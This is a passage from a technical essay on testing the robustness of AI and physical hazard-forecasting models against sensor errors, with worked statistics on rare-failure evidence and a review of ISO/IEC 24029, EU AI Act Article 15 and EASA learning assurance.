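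The 22 physical models passed 76 percent of the tests that applied to them, and the seven AI-based models passed 74 percent. An LSTM already trained for flood forecasting failed 6 of its 11 tests. The two-point difference between the groups means little, because almost half of the model–test pairs had no score, usually for lack of the necessary model outputs. The types of failure are more informative. Models failed on responses to changed inputs and on limits to water stores, but most could balance their water over ten years, which evidently doesn't ensure a correct response when rainfall changes.

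### Conserving mass when the rainfall is wrong

Conserving mass can even do harm if the rainfall data are biased. Over many years, the amount of water stored in a catchment changes little, so

runoff ≈ rainfall − evaporation

Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 600 mm evaporates and 400 mm runs off. If wind makes the gauges read 10 percent low, the model receives only 900 mm. If it estimates evaporation correctly, it predicts 300 mm of runoff, so a 10 percent error in rainfall causes a 25 percent error in predicted runoff.

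Calibration can correct the average by reducing evaporation to 500 mm, but the two errors then cancel only in a typical year. They don't cancel in a big storm on soaked ground, when there is hardly any evaporation to reduce. If 100 mm falls and the gauges record 90 mm, the model is 10 mm short and can make up the difference only from the water it already has in storage.

A network without the water-balance constraint can learn to multiply the recorded rain by 1.11 if the gauges had the same bias throughout training. If better gauges later replace them, the network will still multiply by 1.11 and its forecasts will be too high. Removing the constraint therefore helps with a stable bias, but not with a new fault or with drift that began after training.

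Some hydrologists have suggested that LSTMs predict river flow better than physical models because of this freedom. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), using 530 US basins and two rainfall datasets, NLDAS and Daymet. The datasets differ in total rainfall, and Daymet's totals are probably too high in the eastern half of the country. Frame and colleagues fitted three models to each dataset: an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM whose structure forces it to conserve mass, and the Sacramento model, a physical model calibrated separately for each basin. The table gives the median KGE.

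| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Daymet | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The Sacramento model did much worse with the biased Daymet data, whereas both LSTMs did slightly better. Daymet apparently contains more useful information about river flow despite its bias, which the LSTMs could correct for but the Sacramento model couldn't.

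Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass conservation reduces accuracy but explains only a small part of the gap between LSTMs and physical models. The evidence for any reduction is weak. With Daymet, the ordinary LSTM had the higher KGE in 323 basins and the mass-conserving one in 208, but with NLDAS the mass-conserving LSTM had the higher KGE in 282 basins and the ordinary one in 249. The ordinary LSTM scored slightly better with both datasets on a separate measure of how much information the predictions contain about the observed flow. The Sacramento model's difficulty with biased rain therefore seems to come mainly from its fixed equations for how water moves through a catchment, and much less from conserving mass.

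However, a mass-conserving network can handle too much rain more easily than too little. Some cells in the mass-conserving LSTM collect water that never reaches the river, such as water lost to evaporation. These cells can absorb excess rain, but no cell can add water that the gauges missed. Wind makes gauges read low, so a dataset with too little rain would have been a harder and more realistic test.

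Many physical models don't strictly conserve mass. The version of HBV that Reichert and colleagues used multiplies snowfall by a correction factor, partly to allow for measurement errors, and GR4neige lets catchments exchange groundwater with their neighbours. In *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), an LSTM with no mass constraint balanced total runoff and river flow over nine years about as well as the physical model it was compared with, which has settings that let water disappear underground.

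### A tsunami forecast with sensor noise in its equations

HBV treats its rainfall input as exact. The physical system that Henneking and colleagues designed for tsunamis off the Pacific Northwest instead includes the sensor noise in its equations. It uses Bayesian inversion, which works backwards from measurements to their possible causes and gives each cause a probability. The measurements are pressures at the seafloor, and the cause is the movement of the seafloor during an earthquake:

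d = Fm + noise

Here d is the pressure readings, m is the seafloor's movement at every place and moment (more than a billion numbers), and F represents the equations for sound and gravity waves in the ocean. Venkat, Henneking and Ghattas (2026), in *Sensor Placement for Tsunami Early Warning via Large-Scale Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, give the uncertainty that remains after the readings arrive:

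C = (F′N⁻¹F + P⁻¹)⁻¹

N is the covariance matrix of the sensor noise, and P is the uncertainty about the seafloor before any readings. The best estimate of the movement is CF′N⁻¹d. As in data assimilation, noisier sensors get less weight, and someone has to specify how large the errors are. Engineers can also include noise shared between sensors in N.

The estimate and the forecast of wave height are both fixed linear functions of the readings. Engineers can therefore calculate, before any earthquake happens, the forecast's sensitivity to every sensor and the exact worst case for errors of a given size. Such an exact calculation is rarely possible for large neural networks.

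Henneking and colleagues simulated a magnitude 8.7 earthquake along the whole fault and a magnitude 8.6 earthquake along its northern part. They added 1 percent random noise to seven minutes of simulated pressure readings and forecast the waves at 21 offshore locations. The table gives the relative errors for two hypothetical sensor networks.

| Earthquake | Forecast | 600 sensors | 175 sensors |
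|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fault | Seafloor movement | 29.6% | 36.1% |
| Whole fault | Wave height | 18.6% | 22.1% |
| Northern part | Seafloor movement | 27.7% | 31.7% |
| Northern part | Wave height | 18.1% | 19.6% |

Removing 425 of the 600 sensors increased the wave-height error by at most 3.5 percentage points. The system could not recover the fine detail of the seafloor's movement, but that detail has little effect on the waves. With only 1 percent noise, most of the remaining error probably comes from this missing detail, not from the sensors.

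These tests favoured the system. They used the same wave equations to simulate the readings and to interpret them, so they could not reveal errors in the equations, and the noise had the normal distribution that the method assumes. Mulia and colleagues' neural network for Japan has a different task, forecasting flood depths on land, and its tests used different earthquakes and input errors. Comparing the two sets of results therefore can't show which approach is safer.

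Including noise in the equations doesn't protect against a broken sensor either. The formula for C doesn't contain the readings, d, so the stated uncertainty is the same whether the sensors agree or one of them is stuck. Suppose the uplift at one spot is uncertain by 2 m before the earthquake and a single sensor measures it with a typical error of 0.5 m. The weight on the reading is 2² / (2² + 0.5²) = 0.94, and the stated uncertainty afterwards is 0.49 m. If a fault makes the sensor read 2 m too high, the estimate is 1.9 m too high, almost four times the stated uncertainty, which stays at 0.49 m.

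The physical system does make it easier to remove a faulty sensor once somebody has identified it. Engineers can delete the sensor from the equations and recalculate without simulating the waves again, whereas a neural network needs training to handle missing inputs. Venkat and colleagues used this property to choose the best 175 of the 600 sites, which took 12 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Their layout reduced the uncertainty more than any of 10,000 random layouts. They assumed that every sensor has the same amount of noise, independent of the others, so the best layout might differ if neighbouring sensors shared a cable that could fail.

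## What a robustness test must measure

The German river study scored ten years of daily flow predictions under worst-case errors, and the Hurricane Florence study followed one storm under random noise. Neither result shows how many floods a flood service will miss because of bad readings. To measure that, a tester has to start with the errors of the actual instruments, run every step between the sensor and the warning, and count the resulting errors in the warnings.

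### From calibration records to simulated errors

The tester first lists what can go wrong with each sensor, including noise, drift and outages, and then estimates the size of each error from records. Suppose technicians have checked a river gauge against a surveyed benchmark 40 times. The average difference estimates the gauge's bias, a trend in the differences indicates drift, and the remaining scatter is noise. Forty checks give the size of the noise to within about 11 percent, but they are too few to rule out rare faults. Even if none found a gross error, the gauge could still be grossly wrong 7 percent of the time. Maintenance logs are a better source for outages. The tester should count outages during floods separately, because gauges fail more often then.

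The next step is to draw random errors of these sizes. Independent draws are the easiest but usually make the test too mild. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, tested models that predict solar power from weather forecasts, and made each hour's error depend on the one before:

e(t) = ρ · e(t−1) + η(t)

Here η is a new random number with variance 1 − ρ², which keeps the variance of e at 1, and ρ sets how long errors persist. With ρ = 0.9, averaging a week of 168 hourly readings reduces the error by a factor of 3, the same as averaging 9 readings with independent errors. If all 168 errors were independent, the factor would be 13.

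Chen and colleagues based the pattern of errors on past differences between HRRR forecasts and measurements, and made the errors larger under cloud. When they changed the total sunlight, they also recalculated its direct and diffuse parts, because separate errors in each could produce a physically impossible combination. Similarly, a flood test that changes the hourly rainfall must also change any daily total the network receives to match.

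Errors can also be shared between sensors. To give any two gauges an error correlation of r, the tester can use

eᵢ = s(√r · u + √(1 − r) · vᵢ)

where s is the size of the error, u is one random number shared by all the gauges, and vᵢ is a separate one for each gauge. Gauges that share a radio link can have their own u.

Realistic correlation between errors doesn't always change the result much. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested three AI weather models by inserting temperature data into running forecasts and measuring the effect on the winds. Adding correlated errors to the temperatures changed that effect by at most 3.5 percentage points. A tester can find out whether correlation matters for a particular system by running the test with and without correlated errors.

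Testing a network with one kind of sensor error can't replace testing it with another. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) trained networks to detect events in recordings from Japanese seismometers, a fibre-optic cable in a Utah borehole and industrial machinery. The score was AUC, the chance that a network rates a random recording with an event above a random one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With four of eight sensors lost, a simple network and a more elaborate one scored nearly the same, 0.986 and 0.982. When the noise was about 1.8 times as powerful as the signal, the simple network scored only 0.572, while the more elaborate one scored 0.939.

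### Running the whole warning chain

The tester then runs each event through the complete system twice, once with the original readings and once with errors added. Both runs have to include the data checks, because these can reject readings from a real flood. The test also has to include quiet periods so that the tester can count false alarms.

ShakeAlert's developers test new software on a platform that replays more than 120 past events as if the data were arriving live (Cochran, Kohler and colleagues, 2018, *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System*). Besides local earthquakes, the events include sensor calibrations, dead channels, leap-second corrections and large distant earthquakes, any of which might set off a false alarm. The new software also runs on live data for at least two weeks. Testers run four to eight copies of the system and average the results, because the order in which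 the software processes the stations varies slightly between runs and can change the number of alerts.

In one such test with 40 past earthquakes, the system issued a useful alert for 28, was too late for 4 and missed 8. The replays left out station outages and delays in data transmission, which Cochran and colleagues planned to add later. They therefore could not have revealed problems like the late data at Ridgecrest the following year or the communications fault behind the false alarm of December 2025.

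The tester should count results separately for each level of severity. If a test contains 980 minor floods and 20 severe ones, a system that catches every minor flood but misses half of the severe ones still has an overall catch rate of 99 percent.

For earthquakes, severity also varies from place to place. Cochran and colleagues choose a level of shaking and check every point on a map grid. A point counts as correctly warned only if the alert comes before the shaking. They divide the number of correctly warned points by the number that shook at least that hard, then divide the number of falsely warned points by the same total. The second ratio can exceed 1. A value of 2 means the system falsely warned twice as many points as shook that hard.

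Combining these counts into a single score requires deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. One of ShakeAlert's summary scores averages the scores for all the earthquakes, counting a miss as zero, and subtracts one percentage point for each false alert. A typical successful alert scored 83 percent, so missing one of 40 earthquakes lowers the average by about two points, about as much as two false alerts would. Most people would consider that far too small a penalty for a missed earthquake. Separate counts let each user decide how to weigh misses against false alerts.

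### θ-robustness and robustness curves

Levene and Harris propose a general measure called θ-robustness, which is much simpler to calculate. For one random draw of noise, let the mean squared error over n test cases be

MSE(ε) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + εᵢ))²

where yᵢ is the true value and εᵢ is the noise added to input xᵢ. Then θ is the smallest number for which

P(MSE(ε) ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, θ is the level that the mean squared error stays below in 95 percent of draws. It is estimated by Monte Carlo simulation. A lower θ means a more robust network.

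They do this for noise levels σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where 1 means noise as large as the input's own standard deviation. Dividing each θ by the error without noise gives a robustness curve, which starts near 1 and reaches 2 when the squared error has doubled. They then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

F(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

d is the lowest error level, a is the highest, b sets the steepness and c is the noise level at which the error rises fastest. The curves fit closely. An engineer could compare a real sensor's known noise with the noise level at which the error doubles.

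Levene and Harris's ranking from these curves is much less useful. They rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, using (F − d)/(a − d), and find the fraction of the noise range over which each curve lies below each of the others. A network's robustness index is the average of its fractions. The table compares this index with the unscaled curves for five networks. The last column comes from setting σ = 1 in the fitted curves.

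| Network | Index | Noise level at which squared error doubles | Squared error at σ = 1, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.99 | 0.055 | 94 times |
| Flu vaccination | 0.66 | 0.073 | 52 times |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5 times |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 0.28 | never | 1.9 times |
| Handwritten digits | 0.17 | 0.15 | 29 times |

The cancer-deaths network ranks as the most robust of the five, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. The heart-disease network's error never doubles, yet it ranks fourth. Rescaling causes this by removing the height of each curve. The cancer-deaths curve has a ceiling of 242, so at a value of 94 it has completed only 39 percent of its rise. The heart-disease curve rises only from 1.1 to 2.2 and has completed 78 percent of that rise. The index favours the cancer-deaths network because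 its error is still far below its ceiling. That ceiling is itself an extrapolation, since the curve is steepest at σ = 0.97 and the data stop at 1.

The cancer-deaths network is also a poor test case. Its only input is the calendar year, and Levene and Harris tested it on the same 31 points they trained it on. Its error doubles when the year is off by about six months. Levene and Harris describe this network and the flu network as proofs of concept.

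Ranking the networks by the noise level at which their errors double would be better but would still penalize accurate networks. For the three classification networks, the error is the Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities. The heart-disease network scores 0.106 without noise, and a network that always predicted 50 percent would score 0.25, only 2.4 times as much. The handwritten-digit network scores 0.014 without noise, and giving all ten digits equal probability would score 0.45, 33 times as much. The fitted ceilings, 2.2 and 31, are close to these ratios. So the height of a curve mostly reflects the network's accuracy without noise.

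The same problem would arise with flood predictions. Suppose one network has a typical error of 0.1 m and another has 0.4 m, and sensor noise adds an independent error of 0.2 m to both. The first network's squared error grows fivefold and the second's grows by a quarter, but the first is still twice as accurate, with a typical error of 0.22 m against 0.45 m. Testers should therefore compare the networks' errors in metres, on the same river.

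### Why a good average can hide missed warnings

θ limits the average error over a whole test, which says little about any single forecast. If noise gives each of 10,000 forecasts an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and there are no other errors, θ is 0.041 m², equivalent to 0.202 m. One forecast in 20 is still wrong by more than 0.39 m.

Average scores are even less informative when the errors are concentrated in floods. Suppose a river is in flood for 20 hours of the year and peaks at 5.5 m, and the alarm threshold is 5.0 m. With noisy readings, network A has a typical error of 0.2 m all year. Network B has a typical error of 0.05 m in ordinary hours but forecasts 1 m too low throughout the flood. Over the year, B's root-mean-square error is 0.07 m, compared with 0.2 m for A. But B forecasts a peak of 4.5 m and gives no warning, whereas A has only a 0.6 percent chance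 of forecasting a peak below the threshold.

Tong and colleagues found a milder version of this when they left out the two tributary gauges near Chicago. The basin-wide average hardly changed, but on Salt Creek, one of those tributaries, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency for the April 2013 flood fell from 0.60 to 0.35, and the predicted peak came seven hours late instead of four. Giving the network terrain and rainfall data reduced the average depth error for that flood from 13.7 to 8.4 percent, but increased the average error in peak depth at the gauges from 3.1 to 6.3 percent, mostly because of one gauge.

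AUC has a different weakness in that it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied networks that detect cars with laser sensors and reject detections that are too uncertain. In rain, their AUC for telling correct detections from wrong ones was 0.856, slightly higher than the 0.844 in clear weather. But with a rejection threshold chosen in clear weather, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9 to 17 percent. The rain data came from only 24 recordings, so these figures are rough. Similarly, if a storm disabled some of a flood service's gauges, AUC could fail to show that the service's fixed alarm threshold no longer suited the noise.

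### Measuring lost lead time

A correct warning can still come too late. In *Predict and Resist*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured how noise affects the lead time of a network that predicts car crashes from dashcam video. Their time-to-accident score is the time between the first frame in which the predicted probability exceeds a threshold and the crash, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. They also report average precision, which measures how well the network separates crash clips from normal ones. The table gives the results for one dataset of five-second clips.

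| Noise level | Average precision | Mean time to accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 4.29 s |
| 5 | 99.6% | 4.35 s |
| 10 | 98.0% | 3.43 s |
| 20 | 91.6% | 3.05 s |

At noise level 10, the network's average precision fell by less than two points, but its lead time fell by 0.86 seconds, or a fifth. A test that measured only detection would therefore have missed most of the harm.

A long lead time is weak evidence of good prediction without a count of false alarms. When Liu and colleagues removed one part of the training objective, the mean time to accident rose to 5.00 seconds, the full length of the clips, and average precision fell to 33.3 percent. A third of the clips contain crashes, so a network that raised an alarm in the first frame of every clip would get the same scores. The slight gain at noise level 5 could likewise mean that noise made the network quicker to raise alarms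 of any kind.

*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) corrects part of this by counting as false any alarm raised before the danger becomes visible, and by giving a missed accident a lead time of zero. By the same rule, a flood alarm issued three weeks early, before the storm had formed, would be a false alarm. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) points out that very different sequences of predictions can receive nearly the same scores, because the usual measures cover only short periods around the accident.

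ShakeAlert's timeliness score is

100% × (T_max − T) / (T_max − T_min)

where T is the time of the alert after the earthquake starts. T_min is the average time for P waves to reach the four nearest stations, and T_max is when S waves reach the edge of the area where people are likely to feel the shaking. If T_min is 3 seconds and T_max is 30, an alert after 12 seconds scores 67 percent. By then, S waves moving at 3.5 km a second have already travelled 42 km, so the people nearest the epicentre, where shaking is usually strongest, have had no warning.

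Average lead time doesn't show whether some events lost their warning entirely. If sensor errors reduce the lead time for each of ten floods from 20 hours to 16, the average is 16 hours. It is also 16 hours if eight floods keep their 20 hours and two get no warning. A better measure is the share of events for which people still have enough time to act, such as 5 to 15 seconds to take cover from an earthquake.

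### How much evidence a low failure rate needs

An earthquake detector that makes a decision every second makes about 32 million decisions a year. Even if only one in a million produces a false alarm, the public gets about 32 false alarms a year.

If each decision fails with probability p, the chance that n independent decisions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, that chance must be at most 5 percent, which gives

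n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of one in a million, this requires about 3 million decisions without a failure, or five weeks of continuous operation. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million decisions. ShakeAlert's minimum live test lasts two weeks, and two weeks without a false alarm would be compatible with up to 78 false alarms a year. Showing that there is at most one a year would take three years without a false alarm.

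Missed events are harder to test because severe events are rare.

| Severe events, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Recording 59 severe floods on a river that has one every ten years would take almost 600 years. Combining data from many rivers helps, but the result is then an average, and predictions for one river could be much worse than for the rest.

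Even when a test finds failures, the estimated failure rate is uncertain. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated rate of 0.003 and a required limit of 0.001. If the estimate comes from 3 failures in 1,000 runs, a system with a true failure rate of 0.001 would fail 3 or more times in about 8 percent of such tests, so the result doesn't establish that the system exceeds the limit.

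All these numbers assume independent cases, and that assumption is often badly wrong. Patel and Jung ran 240 tests of whether a threshold chosen under one condition still met its target under another. When they counted every laser scan as independent, 168 of the tests were conclusive. But scans from the same recording show the same cars and weather, and when they counted whole recordings instead, only 5 tests were conclusive. Hourly river forecasts have the same problem. Google's 613,000 forecasts in one monsoon season would be enough to show a failure rate as low as about one in 200,000 if they were independent. If they came from 50 separate storms, and none of those storms caused a failure, the test would show only that fewer than 6 percent of storms cause one.

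The failure rate may also change over time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that software updates and changing environments can invalidate the assumption that self-driving cars fail at a constant rate. For a warning system, a test over five quiet weeks in summer provides little evidence about performance in winter storms, and a communications link that fails once every two years will probably not fail during the test.

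Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic argument against relying on testing to establish extremely low failure rates. Aircraft software may need a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight, and showing this by testing one copy in real time would take more than a million years. They also showed that the time falls sharply for a system that receives inputs slowly but processes them quickly, as in flood forecasting. If an hourly forecast takes a tenth of a second to compute, a computer can run 3 million of them in three and a half days, but it is difficult to find 3 million realistic and independent sets of readings to test.

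### What simulated events can add

Simulation is most useful for adding sensor errors to real events. A tester can run each of 20 recorded floods with 1,000 different sets of errors to estimate precisely how often such errors would have suppressed the warnings for those floods. But the 20,000 runs still cover only 20 floods, so they provide almost no information about kinds of flood that aren't among them.

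Simulated events can fill some of these gaps. Large earthquakes with good recordings are rare on the US West Coast, so ShakeAlert's testers use Japanese records and a few synthetic earthquakes. Smith, Graves and McGuire (2026), in *Earthquake Early Warning Testing*, are adding more synthetic earthquakes for the San Andreas and Hayward faults and the Cascadia subduction zone, because Japanese records don't reflect the West Coast's geology or station layout.

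Testers can also build difficult cases from real recordings, which can reveal life-threatening weaknesses before real earthquakes do. For *Testing the US West Coast ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, researchers added together recordings of different earthquakes at the same station, shifted in time by up to three minutes, and scaled some up to larger magnitudes. They also removed the stations nearest the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake, a few at a time, to imitate earthquakes farther and farther offshore. The system mostly worked as expected, but *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences*, which gives the full results, reports that foreshocks close to a large earthquake in space and time could make the system miss the large one.

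Finding such a failure shows that it can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how common the conditions are. Testers usually simulate difficult conditions more often than they occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight the results to match real frequencies. Suppose half of the simulated floods include a gauge outage, and the system misses 40 percent of floods with an outage and 5 percent of those without, for a raw miss rate of 22.5 percent. If outages affect 30 percent of real major floods, the correct rate is 15.5 percent. A tester who instead used the gauge's year-round outage rate of 1 percent would get 5.4 percent and be far too confident in the system.

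More simulated events can't correct a simulator that is wrong about the hazard or the sensors. Real events provide only a weak check. If a simulation predicts that the system will miss 1 percent of severe floods and the system then misses 3 of 20 real ones, the simulation is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of that many misses would be about one in a thousand if its prediction were correct. If the system catches all 20, that is much weaker evidence that the simulation is right, since a system that misses 10 percent of severe floods would catch all 20 about one time in eight.

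## What standards and laws ask for

A robustness test can estimate how often bad readings will suppress a warning, but someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. The main international standard on neural network robustness leaves that decision to the organisation doing the test. The European Union's AI Act includes a robustness requirement, but the requirement won't apply to any system before December 2027, and most public flood and earthquake warnings will probably fall outside it.

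### ISO/IEC 24029

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish voluntary technical standards, including ISO/IEC 24029, a three-part series on the robustness of neural networks.

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods and sets no requirements. According to the certification company Nemko, it covers three kinds: statistical methods, which measure a network's behaviour under varying conditions; formal methods, which prove properties mathematically; and empirical methods, which rely on experiments, simulation and expert judgement. ISO/IEC (2023) published Part 2 as a full standard. It covers formal methods, including the kind of proof behind a certified bound. Part 3 covers statistical methods and is closest to the tests that hazard researchers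 run. By June 2026, ISO/IEC had registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval.

Under the draft of Part 3 that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment, an organisation lists the type and intensity of the input errors its network should withstand, and justifies the list, before building the network. The draft's examples include random noise, interference from power lines and the degradation of networked sensors. The organisation then sets a threshold for each error and tests the network against the errors one at a time where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Once the network is in use, the organisation must regularly collect new data and repeat the test with the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

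The draft also recommends checking whether new hardware or a change in numerical precision affects robustness. Selz and Craig found, for example, that the growth of tiny errors in two weather models depended on the type of processor.

The draft gives no numbers for the thresholds. Each organisation must choose its own in advance, based on the task, the setting and existing good practice. It also sets no minimum number of test cases, so a flood service could set a strict limit on missed floods and then test it on 20 severe floods, which is far too few.

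The draft's definition of a pass is a bigger problem. One of its methods compares performance with and without the errors and counts the network as robust if the drop is below the threshold. The network that always predicts 3 m would pass every such test, because its performance is equally bad either way. A limit on the drop can also favour the worse of two working networks. In the earlier example, sensor noise raised one network's typical error from 0.10 to 0.22 m and the other's from 0.40 to 0.45 m. If the largest permitted increase were 0.10 m, the first network would fail and the second would pass, although the second network's error with noise is about twice as large. A separate accuracy requirement would prevent this, so the drop should never be the only test.

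The draft also treats low entropy, meaning a confident predicted distribution, as a sign of robustness. In a hazard forecast, low entropy can indicate the opposite, because a good network should become less certain if half the gauges stop reporting.

Some of the draft's other methods could detect a network that responds too little. One example adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a network's rating of the text's mood doesn't become more negative. Reichert and colleagues' test with 10 percent more rain works the same way. But the draft makes such tests optional, so an organisation can follow it without checking that a network predicts more water when there is more rain.

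### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and suggests technical redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve this. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a 2026 amendment to the Act left Article 15 unchanged.

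A stuck river gauge clearly counts as a fault, although the article doesn't mention sensors. The required level of resilience is much less clear, because "as possible" isn't measurable. Article 9 also requires the provider, usually the developer, to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Like ISO/IEC 24029, the law requires a threshold but doesn't specify its value.

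Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses worst-case inputs only under cybersecurity, as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. If a gale happened to distort the readings of a hundred rain gauges in the most harmful direction, the general duty of resilience would apply instead. A provider could therefore limit worst-case testing to deliberate attacks and leave out measurement errors caused by weather.

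### Whether a hazard warning is high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the purposes listed in Annex III. A public flood warning isn't normally part of a regulated product, so Annex III matters most here.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't mention forecasts of floods, storms, earthquakes or tsunamis. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component, and a network that predicts floods fits part of it. A component now has a safety function if its intended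 purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. But it must also serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

The same forecast could therefore be high-risk for one user and unregulated for another:

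| Use of the flood or earthquake forecast | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Alerts to the public's phones | No |
| Shutting a pumping station that supplies drinking water | Yes |
| Closing an underpass to traffic | Yes |
| Deciding which streets rescue crews go to first | Yes, under a separate entry on emergency dispatch |
| Stopping trains | Possibly, but mainly under rail safety rules |

If a river gauge reads half a metre low, one system may fail to send a phone alert and another may leave an underpass open. The missed alert may endanger far more people, but, oddly, only the underpass system is legally required to be robust.

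Having a person check the forecasts wouldn't change the classification. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid being classified as one. Dublin's flood pilot, in which council staff review every alert, is probably outside the high-risk category anyway, because Annex III doesn't list flood defences. The guidelines could change before the Commission adopts them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that they won't be binding even then, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

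### Later deadlines and a missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public water authority that installs a high-risk flood-prediction network in December 2026 could run it for more than three and a half years before Article 15 applies.

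One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Such a standard would largely determine what a phrase like "as resilient as possible" means in practice.

In May 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC began a combined standard on accuracy and robustness, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. Progress on the wider set of AI standards was slow, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They have since put accuracy and robustness in separate parts of the series. Accuracy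 is now Part 4, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows, and robustness is Part 5, for which DIN gives a start date of 4 August 2026.

Work on other AI Act standards is further along. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview from July, lists a published standard for quality management and drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight. About sixteen months separate the start of work on the robustness standard from the first legal deadline. If the standard isn't ready by then, providers will have to argue for their own interpretation of Article 15, and ISO/IEC 24029 is the obvious starting point.

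### How aviation defines the conditions

Aviation regulators, who have a longer tradition of proving that equipment is safe, have faced the same problem. Makers of conventional aircraft software trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but they can't do that with a network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed the idea of learning assurance, which means collecting evidence about the data, the training and the finished network to show that the network works reliably.

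EASA's guidance begins by defining the conditions in which the whole system is supposed to work, called the operational domain, and those for the machine learning part alone, called the operational design domain. For a flood network, the whole system's domain might be a particular river in all seasons, with at least four of its six gauges working. The network's domain would give a range for every input, such as river levels from 0 to 9 m and rainfall up to 200 mm an hour, along with the noise and gaps in the data that the network must tolerate. It should also describe which combinations of inputs can occur, because heavy rain and an air temperature of −10 °C may each be within range but make no sense together.

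An applicant then has to show that the trained network is stable throughout this domain, meaning that small input changes, such as those from sensor noise, don't cause disproportionate changes in output. The applicant must separately test the network in adverse conditions, including unusual cases and inputs from outside the domain. During operation, the system should check that its inputs are still within the domain.

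This is much more specific than Article 15 and would suit ordinary river forecasts well, but record floods are harder. The Hathidah forecast was for the highest level in the gauge's history, so a domain based on past records would have excluded the event that mattered most. An aircraft system that leaves its domain can hand control to the pilot, but a forecaster needs the network most when a flood is outside the domain, and may have nothing better to use. A warning service would have to extend the domain beyond its records with simulated floods, or have a physical model ready to use instead.

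Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the aviation guidance sets high-level objectives but gives applicants little detail on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network. A flood service would have the same difficulty turning "all seasons on this river" into a list of input errors.

In November 2025, EASA published its first formal rule proposal on AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Dublin's flood pilot resembles the first kind, since staff decide what to do with each alert. ShakeAlert sends alerts before anyone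 can review them, so even EASA's proposal would offer little guidance for a neural network in that position.

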